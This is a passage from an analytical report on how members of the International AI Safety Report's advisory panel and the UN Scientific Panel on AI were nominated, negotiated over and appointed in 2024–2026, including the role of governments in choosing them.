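Officials held 18 of the 31 filled seats, or 15 of 28 counting only countries' nominees. The exact number depends on how borderline cases are classified. The Dutch nominee is a research fellow at a council that advises the government, and the Ukrainian nominee chairs an expert committee on AI. Counting both as officials would raise the number of national officials to 17.

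South Korea's nominee, Lee Kyoung Mu, is counted here as an academic, although the notice lists him as "Technical Adviser to the Honourable Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy". That is word for word the title of Nigeria's nominee, and someone almost certainly copied the wrong line. The original list of February 2024, the interim report and the UK government's edition of January 2025 all list Lee as a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University.

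The officials among the nominees have very different jobs. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom all nominated chief science advisers. Türkiye nominated the head of EU and foreign relations at its industry ministry, and the United States nominated a lawyer from its Department of Commerce. The United Arab Emirates' nominee was an associate project manager in a government AI office, and the UN's nominee was an under-secretary-general. Some of these people are probably better able to judge whether the report will be useful to a ministry than whether it describes the research accurately.

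The academics are not all independent of the state either. China's nominee, Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. Nominees can also change category while on the panel. Andrea Monti was a professor of digital law when Italy nominated him, but by January 2025 the list gave his position as legal expert to a government undersecretary.

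Governments can bring in people whom Bengio would have kept out. He excluded private-sector representatives from contributing to the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. But Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, and Mexico had nominated the chairman of the company Q Element, so both could comment on the drafts as panel members. Bengio dropped the exclusion for later editions and invited evidence from companies.

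### Who stayed and who left?

Of the 33 seats, 24 have had the same occupant since February 2024. The other nine changed as follows.

| Seat | February 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Fox | Fox | vacant | Zhu |
| France | Avrin | Avrin | Avrin | new member |
| Ireland | Seoighe | Seoighe | Seoighe | new member |
| Kenya | vacant | Mwamanzi | Kerema | Kerema |
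| OECD | no seat | Sheehan | Plonk | Plonk |
| Philippines | vacant | Ligot | vacant | new member |
| United Arab Emirates | Alserkal | Alserkal | AlMalek | AlMalek |
| United Kingdom | McLean | Johnson | Johnson | Johnson |
| United States | Khan | Khan | Warren | none |

(The new members for France, Ireland and the Philippines are Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght; the 2026 edition's author list does not match names to countries.)

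That makes ten replacements in two years, counting seats that stood empty for a while. Kenya accounts for two of them. Mary Kerema was its interim nominee in May 2024, Nusu Mwamanzi then replaced her, and Kerema later returned. Six of the nine seats changed between January and July 2025. The timing fits the membership review due after the Paris AI summit that February, though the lists don't include reasons for individual changes.

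Officials left more often than other members. Of the 30 people on the original list, 15 were officials by the counting rule above, and five of them had left by 2026. The only one of the other 15 to leave was Bronwyn Fox, then chief scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. These numbers are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if a government treats the seat as part of an official's job and passes it to the next person in that job. Fox's case partly fits too, because she had moved to a university by January 2025 and Australia's next nominee, Liming Zhu, also came from CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

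Two replacements followed a change of ruling party. Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the US Commerce Department, replaced Saif Khan after President Trump took office in January 2025. Khan had been a senior adviser to the commerce secretary under President Biden. In Britain, Labour won power in July 2024, and Chris Johnson had replaced Angela McLean by January 2025. The British change looks less political, since both are government scientists and Johnson is chief scientific adviser in the department responsible for the report.

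A new government does not always mean a new nominee. Power also changed hands in Germany and South Korea in 2025, and both kept the people they had nominated before. One runs a research centre and the other is a professor, so neither seat depended on a post in the previous government. (France changed prime minister in September 2025, and its nominee had left by the following February, but the president was the same throughout.)

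The United States had no nominee on the panel for the 2026 edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the other 29 of the original 30 nominating countries. It is unclear exactly when Warren's role ended. A November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) still counted 30 countries, but this doesn't establish that Warren was still serving, because the July notice had also counted 30 when two of their seats were empty. Bengio has said that the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version.

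### Why it matters that governments choose only the advisers

A poor nomination does limited harm because nominees do not write the report. Suppose Dr Banda's country had a seat on the panel and her ministry sent the minister's press officer instead of her. He could only send in comments, which the writers could ignore, whereas on UNSCEAR he would help approve the committee's reports. The country would lose the benefit of Dr Banda's advice, but someone who understood speech recognition could still write about it in the report.

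The arrangement also makes the report less vulnerable when a government leaves. The Safety Report's American writers had never depended on a government nomination, so the report needed no substitute like the one American universities organised for the IPCC.

However, much depends on Bengio's choice of authors, and he is well known for his warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. A government that thinks he has picked too many people who share his outlook can complain, but it can't nominate an author with a different one. Seoighe's objection to the tone of the interim report was partly such a complaint. Britain commissioned Bengio, so it had much more say over the authorship than the other 29 states, even if it never tried to influence the text.

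The split between advisers and writers also affects who speaks for poorer countries. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia all have nominees on the panel, but no writer of the 2026 edition lists an institution in any of them. Their governments can point out when a draft overlooks conditions in their countries, but they have no assurance that anyone with experience of those conditions will write the relevant passage. In Cash and colleagues' terms, choosing the writers independently probably helps the report's credibility, while its legitimacy in these countries depends more on how seriously the writers take the panel's comments.

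The 2026 edition credits 92 authors, but 32 of them are panel members whose role was to advise, so the author list makes the nominees look more important than they are. The fact that so many nominees work for governments is therefore only weak evidence that governments influenced the text. Comparing successive drafts with each nominee's comments would provide better evidence, but the rules do not require anyone to publish those comments.

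## Why did states disagree over who should choose the UN panel's members?

Britain commissioned the Safety Report, so it could choose a chair and let him appoint the writers. No single government could do that for the UN panel. In September 2024, the General Assembly had decided to create a scientific panel on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, but states still had to settle who would sit on it and who would choose them. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain, known as the co-facilitators, led those negotiations from January to August 2025.

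The two main camps disagreed about what would make the panel trustworthy. Developing countries wanted governments to oversee the panel and elect its leaders, and wanted fair representation for their regions at every level. Richer countries cared more about keeping the scientists independent of governments. The co-facilitators went through four selection methods between late February and early June, and the one they kept left most of the choice to the Secretary-General.

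### Four methods in just over three months

| Date in 2025 | Who would choose the members | What states could do |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | A selection committee would oversee the choice | Not specified |
| 19 March | The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers | Nominate experts and elect the advisers |
| 15 May | A committee of 20 would appoint all 40 members | Nominate and elect half of the committee |
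| 4 June | The Secretary-General would recommend 40 names, and the General Assembly would appoint them | Nominate candidates and vote on the list |

The United Nations' February summary of the consultations so far, *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed open nominations and a selection committee but did not specify who would sit on the committee or who would appoint it. This was a large gap because ambassadors would probably choose different panel members than university presidents would.

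On 19 March the co-facilitators issued their first full text, the zero draft, which no longer included the earlier committee. The International Chamber of Commerce reproduced the draft clause by clause with comments (ICC, 2025). It divided the panel into an Expert Committee of 20 and an Advisory Committee of 40, all serving in a personal capacity. The Expert Committee would oversee all the panel's reports, decide what to research and appoint the chairs of working groups. The Advisory Committee would contribute to the reports under the Expert Committee's lead.

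The General Assembly would have elected two thirds of the members, but the Secretary-General would have appointed the remaining third, who would have had most of the power. The Assembly would have given each of the UN's five regional groups eight of the 40 advisory seats. For the Expert Committee, geographic balance would have been only one of several factors the Secretary-General considered.

After five rounds of discussion, the co-facilitators replaced this design on 15 May with a single panel of 40. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, describes an Independent Appointment Committee that would choose all the panel's members. The Secretary-General would appoint ten people to this committee, and states would nominate and elect the other ten. States would hold the election in a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary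 of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year and comment on the panel's work.

This draft was closest to the IPCC's system, in which governments elect the Bureau and the Bureau selects the authors. But states would have had less control than they have at the IPCC, because they would have elected only half of the committee that chose the panel. If the committee had decided by simple majority, its ten elected members would have needed the support of at least one of the Secretary-General's appointees to put anyone on the panel.

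The proposed appointment committee lasted 20 days. On 4 June the co-facilitators removed it, along with the Plenary on AI, and asked the Secretary-General to run an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. They told delegations in their covering letter (United Nations, 2025) that they had worked from states' proposed edits and from "bridging proposals" on points where states disagreed. Some states may have objected that the committee would need its own round of nominations and an election before it could consider any candidates, and that it gave each camp only half of what it wanted.

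A government that wanted a particular scientist on the panel needed a different strategy under each draft. Under the March draft, Dr Banda's ministry could have nominated her to the Secretary-General as an expert, or campaigned among other delegations to get her elected as an adviser. Under the May draft, it would have done better to get a sympathetic person elected to the appointment committee. From the June draft onwards, it could do little more than nominate her and lobby the Secretary-General's staff.

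The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, had not asked to give the Secretary-General this much discretion. The June method looks like a common diplomatic compromise, in which two camps that cannot agree on how much power governments should have leave the decision to an official both can lobby.

### Small changes of wording from June to August

Later drafts kept the method in the UN General Assembly draft of 4 June but changed the conditions attached to it. The table compares that draft with those of 24 June and 17 July and with the resolution the Assembly adopted on 26 August.

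| | 4 June | 24 June | 17 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's list | "closed list" | "list" | "list" | "list" |
| Criteria for the open call | Need not be published | Need not be published | Must be published | Must be published |
| Nominations that deserve "due consideration" | From states and others | From states and others | No such clause | From states |
| No more than two members with the same | No limit | Nationality | Affiliation | Nationality or affiliation |
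| UN employees | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| Disclosure of interests | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Varying levels of technological development | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Taken into account | Taken into account |

The clause on nominations changed most. Under both June drafts, the Secretary-General would give due consideration to nominations from states "and other nominations". The July draft dropped both references, so a government's nominee would have had no formal advantage over any other applicant. In August, only the reference to states was restored. The resolution therefore singles out governments' nominations for consideration, although a university or company could still encourage its staff to apply.

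The July draft dropped the limit on members from one country. The panel could have had a dozen Americans or a dozen Chinese, provided that no more than two worked for the same organisation. The August text restored the nationality cap and kept the limit on affiliation. Without the affiliation limit, one multinational company could have had an American, a Briton, an Indian and a Kenyan employee on the panel.

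Two additions concerned poorer countries. On 24 June the co-facilitators wrote "balanced geographic representation" into the sentence that establishes the panel. In July they told the Secretary-General to take into account candidacies from countries at varying levels of technological development, including developing countries. Under regional balance alone, a region could fill its share with people from its one or two most advanced economies. The July wording addresses this.

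The March zero draft required every candidate to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. By 4 June the text only encouraged disclosure, and on 24 June the co-facilitators made it compulsory again, so the requirement changed less than the June drafts alone suggest. The main improvement since March was that members now had to keep their disclosures up to date after appointment. The 4 June draft also covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest, while later versions refer less explicitly to "all conflicts of interest".

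The ban on UN employees fits a worry that Oweke describes. UN agencies compete for responsibility over digital policy and for a shrinking pool of donations, and some lobby governments for wording that favours them. States therefore wanted the UN to give the panel administrative help but stay out of its decisions, which a UN agency could easily have influenced if its own staff were on the panel.

Dropping the word "closed" probably made little difference, because the Secretary-General still had to recommend exactly as many people as there were seats.

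It is hard to tell who asked for each of these changes. The calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists five readings of the March draft, three of the May draft, one consultation on the 4 June draft and no meetings on later drafts. Delegations presumably settled the nationality cap and the nominations clause in private.

### What the developing countries wanted

Oweke, the developing countries' former negotiator, writes that their bloc wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts and to have a "tenuous link" through which they could guide the panel's administration and governance. He says the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

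On 19 February 2025, the Group of 77 and China jointly called for a panel structured like the IPCC (Group of 77, 2025). Government representatives would form a plenary, and states would elect a Bureau with fair regional representation. The experts in the working groups would be independent, but would go through a nomination and review process similar to the IPCC's.

On 14 March, two weeks after the publication of the summary that included a selection committee, the Group of 77 said that it "strongly rejects" the committee. The bloc considered it unnecessary because, under its own proposed structure, states would nominate and elect the Bureau, and the scientists would be selected on merit. The zero draft, published five days later, had neither a selection committee nor a plenary of governments.

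Oweke's milder description may still be accurate for the later stages of the talks. Delegations often open by asking for more than they expect to get, and the May draft had already reduced the plenary to a body that would elect half of a committee and discuss the panel's work. By the time of adoption, who chose the members may not have been the Group of 77's main concern. In its statement that day, the group named support for building developing countries' own AI capacity as its first priority and listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" later, among several other aims.

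In both early statements, the bloc of developing countries asked for independent scientists in the working groups writing the reports and for governments in the layers above them. In March it justified the governments' role as a way to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility".

There is a reasonable case for this position. Rich countries have far more AI researchers than poor ones, and those researchers are better known to the likely judges of applications. An open call that rewards reputation could therefore produce a panel much like the existing research elite. Governments have some way to correct this if they elect the panel's leaders, but if they only nominate people, they depend on a UN official sharing their concern. Cash and colleagues described how the same worry about representation led developing countries to question the IPCC in its early years.

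The practical argument against copying the IPCC is that its process is too slow for a UN panel that has to report every year. Oweke points out that the IPCC takes six to seven years over an assessment and IPBES about three, partly because governments, elected officers and experts all have their own stages in the process. A plenary of 193 states could have approved the UN panel's leaders without necessarily slowing it down, but also having the plenary review drafts would almost certainly have delayed the reports.

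### How strongly did richer countries object?

There is less evidence about the other camp, and some of it fits Oweke's account better than the rest. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union when the Assembly adopted the resolution, said that the EU had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence. This supports Oweke's account of the general direction of the EU's position, but it does not show that the EU opposed "any" channel of government influence.

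The EU also accepted a resolution that gives governments several such channels of influence. States can nominate candidates, every state can vote on the list, and the panel's co-chairs must hear governments' views in the Assembly up to twice a year. European governments nominate authors for the IPCC and advisers for the Safety Report, so they can hardly object to nomination in principle. They seem more likely to have opposed government supervision of the panel, or the election of its leaders by states, and given way on weaker forms of influence. Oweke negotiated for the opposing side and may remember the EU's position as more rigid than it was.

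The underlying disagreement was about what makes a panel legitimate, and it became clearer when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The representative of Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia and South Korea, called the panel's scientific excellence and independence "essential to its legitimacy", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Britain's representative made much the same argument. These governments believed that a panel's legitimacy comes from its independence from states, whereas the Group of 77 had treated legitimacy as something that states confer by taking part. Governments that wanted a "legitimate" panel could therefore want opposite rules for choosing its members.

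The United States does not clearly belong to either side. It let the Assembly adopt the resolution on the AI panel without a vote, although at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it. Six months later it objected to the panel's existence as an overreach by the UN, and no change to the selection method would have resolved that objection.

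Oweke reports broad support in both camps for protecting the panel from large technology companies, which fund much AI research and steer it towards commercial uses. The limit on affiliation and the disclosure rule serve that aim, but neither prevents a company's employee from joining.

### Requests from business and civil society

Groups outside government could send written submissions for three weeks in February, early in the process, and the UN held sessions with them on 18 February and 2 April. The UN's calendar lists no later sessions with these groups. The appointment committee, the Secretary-General's list and the nationality cap all appeared in drafts after the April session.

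ICC, which speaks for businesses, argued in its comments on the zero draft that the panel should include industry scientists. It reasoned that many advances in AI come from private companies, so a panel without their staff would know less about how the technology works. It asked for an open nomination process in which governments, companies and other groups could take part, and for individuals to be able to apply to the Advisory Committee. It also welcomed the small size of the Expert Committee, service in a personal capacity and compulsory disclosure.

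Business got much of what it wanted, since the final method has an open call and people who work for companies are eligible. But the resolution reserves no seats for industry, and the August text gives no special consideration to nominations from companies. The panel is also twice the size of the 20-member committee that ICC had praised as agile.

Civil-society groups worried about the direction of the later drafts. On 17 June, the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital published *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), which credited the May draft with important improvements. But the organisation had serious concerns about whether the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting on AI governance for governments and other interested groups, would promote a transparent approach based on human rights. A week later the co-facilitators made disclosure compulsory again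 and required donations to the panel to be made public, though the timing alone does not show that outside pressure led to these changes.

### The Oxford proposal for a council of states

The most detailed attempt to satisfy both camps came from academics. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, responded to the zero draft on 28 April with a plan to give governments a formal role while keeping them out of the writing. (This is the Oxford plan for an advisory council of states that could amend reports.)

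Morse and colleagues would have replaced the zero draft's 40 individual advisers with a council of 40 member states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. Each region might have three or four guaranteed seats, with the rest open to any country. They also wanted an informal norm that the leading AI countries would always have a place, because a council without them would lack credibility.

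Selection would have worked as follows:

1. The Secretary-General's technology office would set criteria and take open nominations.
2. The office would draw up a slate of 15 to 20 people for an expert committee.
3. The council of states would approve the slate, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.
4. The expert committee would appoint another 15 to 20 specialists to each of four working groups.

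A two-thirds majority of 40 is 27, so 14 states could have blocked a slate, but a single government or a small group of allies could not.

The expert committee would have excluded current employees of governments or private companies, as well as consultants who earned significant sums from either. Former employees would have remained eligible. Morse and colleagues thought industry had "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks", so they proposed a separate industry council to advise the experts and allowed up to three people with ties to industry or civil society in each working group.

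Under the plan, independent experts would write the report to protect its scientific standing. States would approve the experts and the final text, which would give governments a reason to regard the report as relevant and to publicise it. Morse and colleagues cited the precedent of civil aviation, where a council of 36 states appoints the technical commission. They chose a two-thirds majority instead of the IPCC's consensus because they doubted that every government would agree in time for a yearly report.

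Where governments decide by consensus, one of them can hold up a sentence. Under the Oxford plan's voting rule, a single government could only add a footnote of dissent. The drawback is that 27 states together could rewrite a sentence against the experts' wishes. The EU might have found a council with that power harder to accept than the appointment committee that the co-facilitators proposed and dropped a few weeks later.

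The exclusion of government employees would also have been difficult to apply, because Morse and colleagues' definition does not make clear whether professors at public universities count as government employees. If they do, Dr Banda would be ineligible, as would a large share of researchers in countries where the state runs most universities. If they do not, the rule would admit scientists at state institutes who depend on their government for salary and promotion, but exclude a part-time consultant to a ministry.

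Under the final resolution, as in the Oxford plan, the Secretary-General runs an open process and proposes a slate for states to approve. However, the whole General Assembly approves the slate, and the Assembly did not adopt the plan's council of states, four fixed working groups, power to amend reports or right to add footnotes of dissent. Candidates who work for a ministry or an AI company must declare it but can still serve. The Oxford plan would have barred the four members whom Oweke counts at big American technology firms from the main expert committee, though they could have competed for the few working-group places open to people from industry.

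## How were the 40 members of the UN panel chosen and appointed?

The UN opened applications on 25 September 2025, thirty days after the General Assembly adopted its resolution on the panel, and closed them on 31 October. UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General announced a list of 40 on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February. Governments could nominate candidates at the start and vote at the end, but they had no formal role in the three months between, when the UN cut more than 2,600 applications to 40 names.

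### From 2,600 applications to a list of 40

The United Nations accepted applications only in English and offered members no pay. It sought people who work on AI itself, people who apply it in fields such as medicine or agriculture, and specialists in its effects on society, including experts in ethics, economics and international law. The final list includes a philosopher and a journalist.

Applications came from more than 140 countries, over 100 of which have no national on the panel. About 1.5 per cent of applicants succeeded overall, but the rate must have varied by country because of the nationality cap. If 300 Indians applied, for example, their success rate could not have exceeded 0.7 per cent. The UN has not published the number of applications from each country, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

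António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had conducted an "independent review" of the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education and science agency UNESCO, and the UN's technology office. The announcement came 96 days after the call for applications closed, so the reviewers had to assess about 27 applications a day, counting weekends and holidays.

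The United Nations says that candidates were first assessed on their expertise in AI or a related field, and that the final 40 were then chosen with discipline, geography, gender and nominations from states also considered. It has not disclosed how many people passed the first stage, or how much each factor counted in the second. The criteria in the open call repeat the resolution's wording almost exactly, so they gave candidates little idea of how reviewers would compare, say, a famous physicist with a less famous expert on child safety.

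The review's independence is also debatable. It was probably independent of any single government, but hardly of Guterres, who runs the UN Secretariat, which includes the technology office. Lennon reports in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* that the office's head, Amandeep Gill, presented the list to journalists with Guterres. UN staff therefore helped choose the panel's members, although the resolution barred UN employees from serving on it. The technology office now coordinates the panel's secretariat, which includes staff from ITU and UNESCO.

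### Who got the seats?

The 40 members are 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. IISD reported that China, Germany and the United States have two members each. This is the most that the nationality cap allows.

The table sorts members by UN regional group and main job, using the nationalities and biographies on the UN's official list. The biographies of Carlos Coello Coello, a Mexican computer scientist, and Song Haitao, who heads a research institute in Shanghai, list no employer. The table counts Coello Coello under universities and Song under public research bodies.

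| Regional group | Countries | Members | University | Company | Public research body | Non-profit or media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 40 | 27 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

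("Others" here include the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye.)

The Western group has about one member for every two countries, while Latin America and the Caribbean has about one for every eight. Under the zero draft of March 2025, each region would have had eight of the 40 advisers. By that standard, the Western group has almost twice its share, and Latin America and the Caribbean has half of its share. The resolution requires geographic balance without defining it, so the Secretary-General had a lot of discretion. The Group of 77 had the most reason to complain, but it recognised his efforts to ensure "broad geographical representation".

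No member of the UN panel has a main job in a government ministry, whereas the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel includes many officials. Some members of the UN panel still have close connections with a state. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy. Andrei Neznamov, classed in the table as a company employee, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned Russian bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

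Four of the seven company employees work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The UN lists their nationalities as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian. No member lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

Nationality is also a poor guide to where the academics work. Eight members have positions at American universities, counting one retired professor, but only two members are American. Four of the eight African members have posts at universities in Europe or North America. Princeton employs the members from Senegal and Latvia, and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, employs the Egyptian member and one of the two Germans. Both universities have therefore reached the limit of two members per affiliation.

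The post is unpaid and takes up a lot of time. Bengio told the Assembly in June that most members had been attending two or three meetings a week, according to a transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). This favours people whose employers let them do the work during working hours, which may partly explain why two thirds of the members are academics.

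At least two members, Bengio and Ravindran, also work on the Safety Report. If the panel and the report agree about a risk, that is therefore somewhat weaker confirmation than agreement between groups with no members in common. When Ravindran joined the panel, his institute, IIT Madras, quoted him as "very honoured to be representing India in this panel of experts". Under the UN's rules he represents only himself, though his remark may have expressed no more than ordinary national pride.

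### Which members did governments nominate?

The UN has not identified the candidates whom states nominated, although the Secretary-General had to give those nominations "due consideration". On its FAQ page, the UN answers the question of who nominated and appointed the members by saying that the Secretary-General recommended 40 candidates and the Assembly appointed them. The answer does not mention any earlier nominations by governments.

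Neznamov seems to be the only member publicly described as a state's nominee. Ukraine's representative called him that at the February vote, while objecting to his connections with Russian institutions.

Algeria's ambassador to the UN passed the call for candidates on to the authorities at home, according to a notice from the University of Jijel. Each regional conference of universities then had to supply at least seven applications, and the national research directorate ten. The higher education ministry would validate these before the researchers applied online. Algeria was preparing far more applications than the two seats it could win, which left the UN to choose among them, and no Algerian got a seat. It is unclear whether the UN treated the validated applications as nominations by the Algerian state.

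Portugal's process seems to have been more relaxed. The *Call for applications for the Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* from FCT, the country's public research funder, directed experts straight to the UN's form and email address. No Portuguese candidate got a seat either.

India, China and the United Kingdom have members on the panel, but they do not appear to have published whether they nominated anyone or how they chose nominees. South Korea's foreign ministry announced that Kim Ju-ho, a computer scientist, had won a place, according to The Korea Times' *Korean professor selected as member of new UN AI panel* (2026). The announcement doesn't show that the government nominated him, because a foreign ministry might well announce the selection of a citizen who had applied on his own.

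A member's government work can suggest who nominated them, but it doesn't establish it. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026) describes Song as leading a Chinese working group on AI within BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies. His institute receives support from Shanghai's city government. These roles make it plausible that Beijing nominated him.

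A list of state nominees would let researchers check whether government support helped applicants. If, for example, governments had nominated 200 of the 2,600 applicants and 20 of them had won seats, the success rate would have been 10 per cent for state nominees and about 0.8 per cent for everyone else. If only three had won seats, both rates would have been about 1.5 per cent, and "due consideration" would have made no visible difference. Even a large gap wouldn't prove favouritism, because the state nominees may have been stronger candidates on average.

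The UN has also not published candidates' scores or the names of the people it passed over. There are good reasons to keep the names private. Some senior researchers would not apply if a rejection became public, and Dr Banda, who applied without telling her ministry, could get into trouble at home. But the UN could publish the number of applications by region, and the number of state nominees who applied and succeeded, without exposing anyone.

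### One vote on all 40 names

The Assembly dealt with the panel at a 41-minute meeting on 12 February, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026). At the same meeting, it appointed two people, one of them American, to the Joint Inspection Unit without a vote. The unit investigates how UN agencies are run.

The General Assembly could have appointed the AI panel without a vote if no state had objected, but the United States asked for a recorded vote, in which the UN lists how each state voted. The vote was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote, which may mean little, since delegations miss votes for many reasons. The news agency AP reported that American allies in Europe and Asia supported the list, as did Russia and China.

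The Assembly voted on a single slate, so no state could reject one person and accept the rest. Ukraine supported the panel but not its Russian member, and could express that only by abstaining and explaining why afterwards. The United States voted against the slate, and therefore against the two Americans on it, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. Both still became members, but they would have needed their government's support to join the IPCC's Bureau or the Safety Report's advisory panel.

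Mexico's representative praised the balance of the list and regretted that a state had requested a vote "on the list as a whole". Separate votes on each person could easily have been worse. Iran and Israel each have a national on the panel, and some states might have used a vote on either scientist to protest against that scientist's government. Removing one person could also have upset the balance of regions or disciplines. But a single vote on the whole list also protects candidates who are weak or have conflicts of interest, and the Assembly had no stage at which to question anyone about their record.

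States were also under some time pressure. They had eight days between the public announcement and the vote, and the panel's first report was due in July. The resolution has no procedure to follow if the Assembly rejects the list. Guterres would presumably have had to recommend a new one, which would have left the members even less time to write the report.

The panel's members, not governments, elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting on 3 March. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, but otherwise leaves the choice to the panel.

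### Why did the United States ask for a vote?

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the selection "non-transparent" and argued that the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue exceeded the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

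Gill had already answered the complaint about the mandate a few months earlier, when American officials rejected international oversight of AI at the 2025 General Assembly. According to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, he called it "a misrepresentation" to suggest that the UN was getting into regulation, and said that regulation would stay with sovereign governments. The resolution supports him, since the panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and the panel has no power to make rules. But an official UN report on the dangers of AI could strengthen the case for regulation without recommending any, and Guterres spoke of the need to "build effective guardrails" when he announced the list. The American objection is therefore a weak description of the panel's powers but a more reasonable prediction of how people will use its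 reports.

The complaint about transparency is stronger. In his statement after the vote, which is the closest the UN has come to answering it, Guterres named the reviewing bodies but did not explain how they compared candidates. The Group of 77 told the Assembly that selection should be transparent, inclusive and based on merit, but it praised the geographical spread of the list, not the openness of the process.

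Still, the UN published more about its selection than the Safety Report's rules require for that report's writers, who can be chosen without an open call. The missing information is also not evidence that authoritarian governments influenced the selection, which was Lovelace's larger worry about international bodies.

Neither complaint fully explains the timing. The panel had the same mandate in August 2025, when the United States let the resolution pass without a vote, and the United Nations' summary of that meeting contains no American criticism of it. The complaint about selection was new, because no one had been named yet in August. But if the United States had objected only to the selection, it would have had little reason to attack the mandate as well.

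A more likely explanation is that American policy became more hostile to UN work on AI in the months between. After the rejection of international oversight came the January 2026 order to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. The appointment was also the last point at which the Assembly had to act before the panel could start work, so it was a natural occasion to put an objection on record. The United States could not realistically have expected to win the vote. (Lovelace did not explain why her government had waited until then.)

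### What happens if a member leaves?

All 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The UN General Assembly did not stagger the terms or say whether members could be reappointed. The entire panel could therefore change on a single day, leaving new members without experienced colleagues. If the Assembly instead reappointed everyone, newer researchers would have to wait another three years to join, in a field that changes much faster than that.

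The resolution has no procedure for replacing a member who dies or resigns. The Secretary-General could recommend someone from among the 2025 applicants, hold another open call or leave the seat empty. The successor does not have to come from the same region. If one of the three Eastern European members resigned and a Western European took the seat, Eastern Europe would lose a third of its seats without any clear breach of the rules.

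A change of job could also cause problems, because the limits on nationality and affiliation and the ban on UN employees apply to candidates at selection. If Dr Banda won a seat and then moved to a company that already employed two members, she would have to declare the new job, but the Assembly did not specify whether she could stay or who would decide.

Members also had to commit to taking a substantial part in the work, but the resolution has no penalty for those who break that commitment. UNSCEAR had an inactive member state for ten years, and the UN panel could have the same problem with an individual member.

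The lack of a removal procedure protects members such as Kumar and Palmer from their own government, but it also means the panel has no established way to remove a member who hides a serious conflict of interest.

The Assembly could settle these questions in its 2027 review. It could instead end the panel's terms of reference, possibly more than a year before the members' terms expire.

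## Do experts chosen by governments follow their governments' line?

When a country appears before an international court, the judge it appointed usually votes for it. Members of UN human rights committees, whose work is closer to that of a scientific panel, seem more independent, although they sometimes side with countries like their own. Nobody appears to have measured whether scientists on assessment panels favour their own governments, since these panels rarely publish who argued for what. Judging how loyal the members of an AI panel are likely to be therefore requires understanding what makes experts loyal, and how far the evidence about judges and committee members applies to scientists.

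### How loyalty can arise without orders

A government can get an expert who follows its line by choosing someone who already agrees with it. Suppose Dr Banda's ministry wants the UN panel to play down the risks of police using speech recognition to monitor phone calls. It could nominate a colleague of hers who has always thought those risks were exaggerated. He would need no instructions from the ministry, so he could sincerely promise not to take any.

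Sarah Brooks, who co-wrote a report on the UN's human rights committees, has described nominations that would fit this pattern. According to her account on the blog Human Rights Defenders, China has consistently sponsored candidates who used to work for its government and now work at institutions with close ties to it. Such a career doesn't prove that a candidate agrees with the government, but it gives officials a long record to judge by.

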